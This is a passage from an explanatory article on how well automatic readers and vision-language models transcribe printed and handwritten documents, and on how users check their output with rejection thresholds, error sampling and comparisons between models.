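| Two traditional readers | 2.8 and 6.1 | 2.5 and 5.7 |
| Five vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |

Changing the order of whole words had little effect, at most 1.65 points, so the problem lies mainly in unfamiliar sequences of letters. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found something similar with signs in photographs, where models read real words correctly but failed on meaningless ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may just be worse at reading strange letter sequences, rather than "repairing" the text towards real words. The experiment also used printed letters, and handwriting leaves more room for guessing.

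### How users check the output

Postal and cheque readers reject doubtful cases, and a person then types in the address or the amount. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that banks considered a cheque reader worth using once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and leave the other half to people. Their own reader was already in commercial use, reading several million cheques a day. Of 646 business cheques with machine-printed amounts, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%.

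A threshold that suits single digits can be too loose for multi-digit numbers. Suppose a reader accepts 91% of handwritten digits and misreads 1% of those, roughly like the 1989 postal network. If its rejections and errors are independent from digit to digit, it accepts all five digits of a postal code only 62% of the time, and about 5% of the codes it accepts contain an error. In practice, one person's handwriting tends to be clear or unclear throughout, so rejections probably cluster in fewer codes.

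Rejection relies on a confidence score, such as the 0.64 for "i" in the CTC example. With a strong language model, though, a score can be high because the text is likely, even if the image hardly supports it. Gardella and colleagues propose testing whether invented text comes with measurable uncertainty. If it does, a program could filter it out.

A person can also transcribe a random sample to calculate the error rate. If 40 of 2,000 characters are wrong, the rate is 2%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points if errors are independent, which they usually aren't. The best model on the Uruguayan pages had a median error rate of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%, because it misread a few pages badly. If one page in 20 fails like this, a sample of ten pages has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

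A second model's transcript can show people where to check the first for errors. Generative History compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcript with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and marked every word where either differed from it. Gemini 3 Pro's transcript had 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation. A person checked the 374 marked differences, about 4% of the text, and found 106 of those errors. Using Flash alone for the comparison would have caught 74, and using Opus alone would have caught 89. Having one model automatically correct another's transcript no longer worked, because recent models introduced about as many errors as they removed.

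The method can't find errors that all the models share. In the 33 errors that remained, all three models had given the same wrong text. About a third of these were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Disagreement between models should expose text invented for an unreadable area, since models tend to invent different words, but it is much less useful for finding errors they all learned from modern text.

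Checking is also easier when a user can quickly find a transcribed word on the page. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) describes a reader, Hunyuan OCR, that supplies each word's coordinates, so a search can highlight the word in the image. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the uncorrected transcript next to the corrected one, because obvious misspellings in the uncorrected version show where the reader had trouble.

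### The same features with different scores

Tests like these show how reliably a whole system, including the steps before and after the network processes the image, reads a particular kind of document. They reveal much less about what the network has learned about letters. A language model and Gemini's corrections together cut the court-roll reader's word error rate by about two fifths, but the weights of the network that processes the image did not change, so its features can't explain the improvement.

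Similar errors can have different causes, so the errors don't identify the features either. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each piece of its output with and without the image. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the image contributed little. In Greek, the image typically contributed less when olmOCR-2-7B replaced a word with another real word than when it confused similar-looking letters. The reverse was true of Qwen3-VL-8B. A transcript alone doesn't show how much a wrong word depended on the image. The comparison does show this, but not which features the model found in the image.
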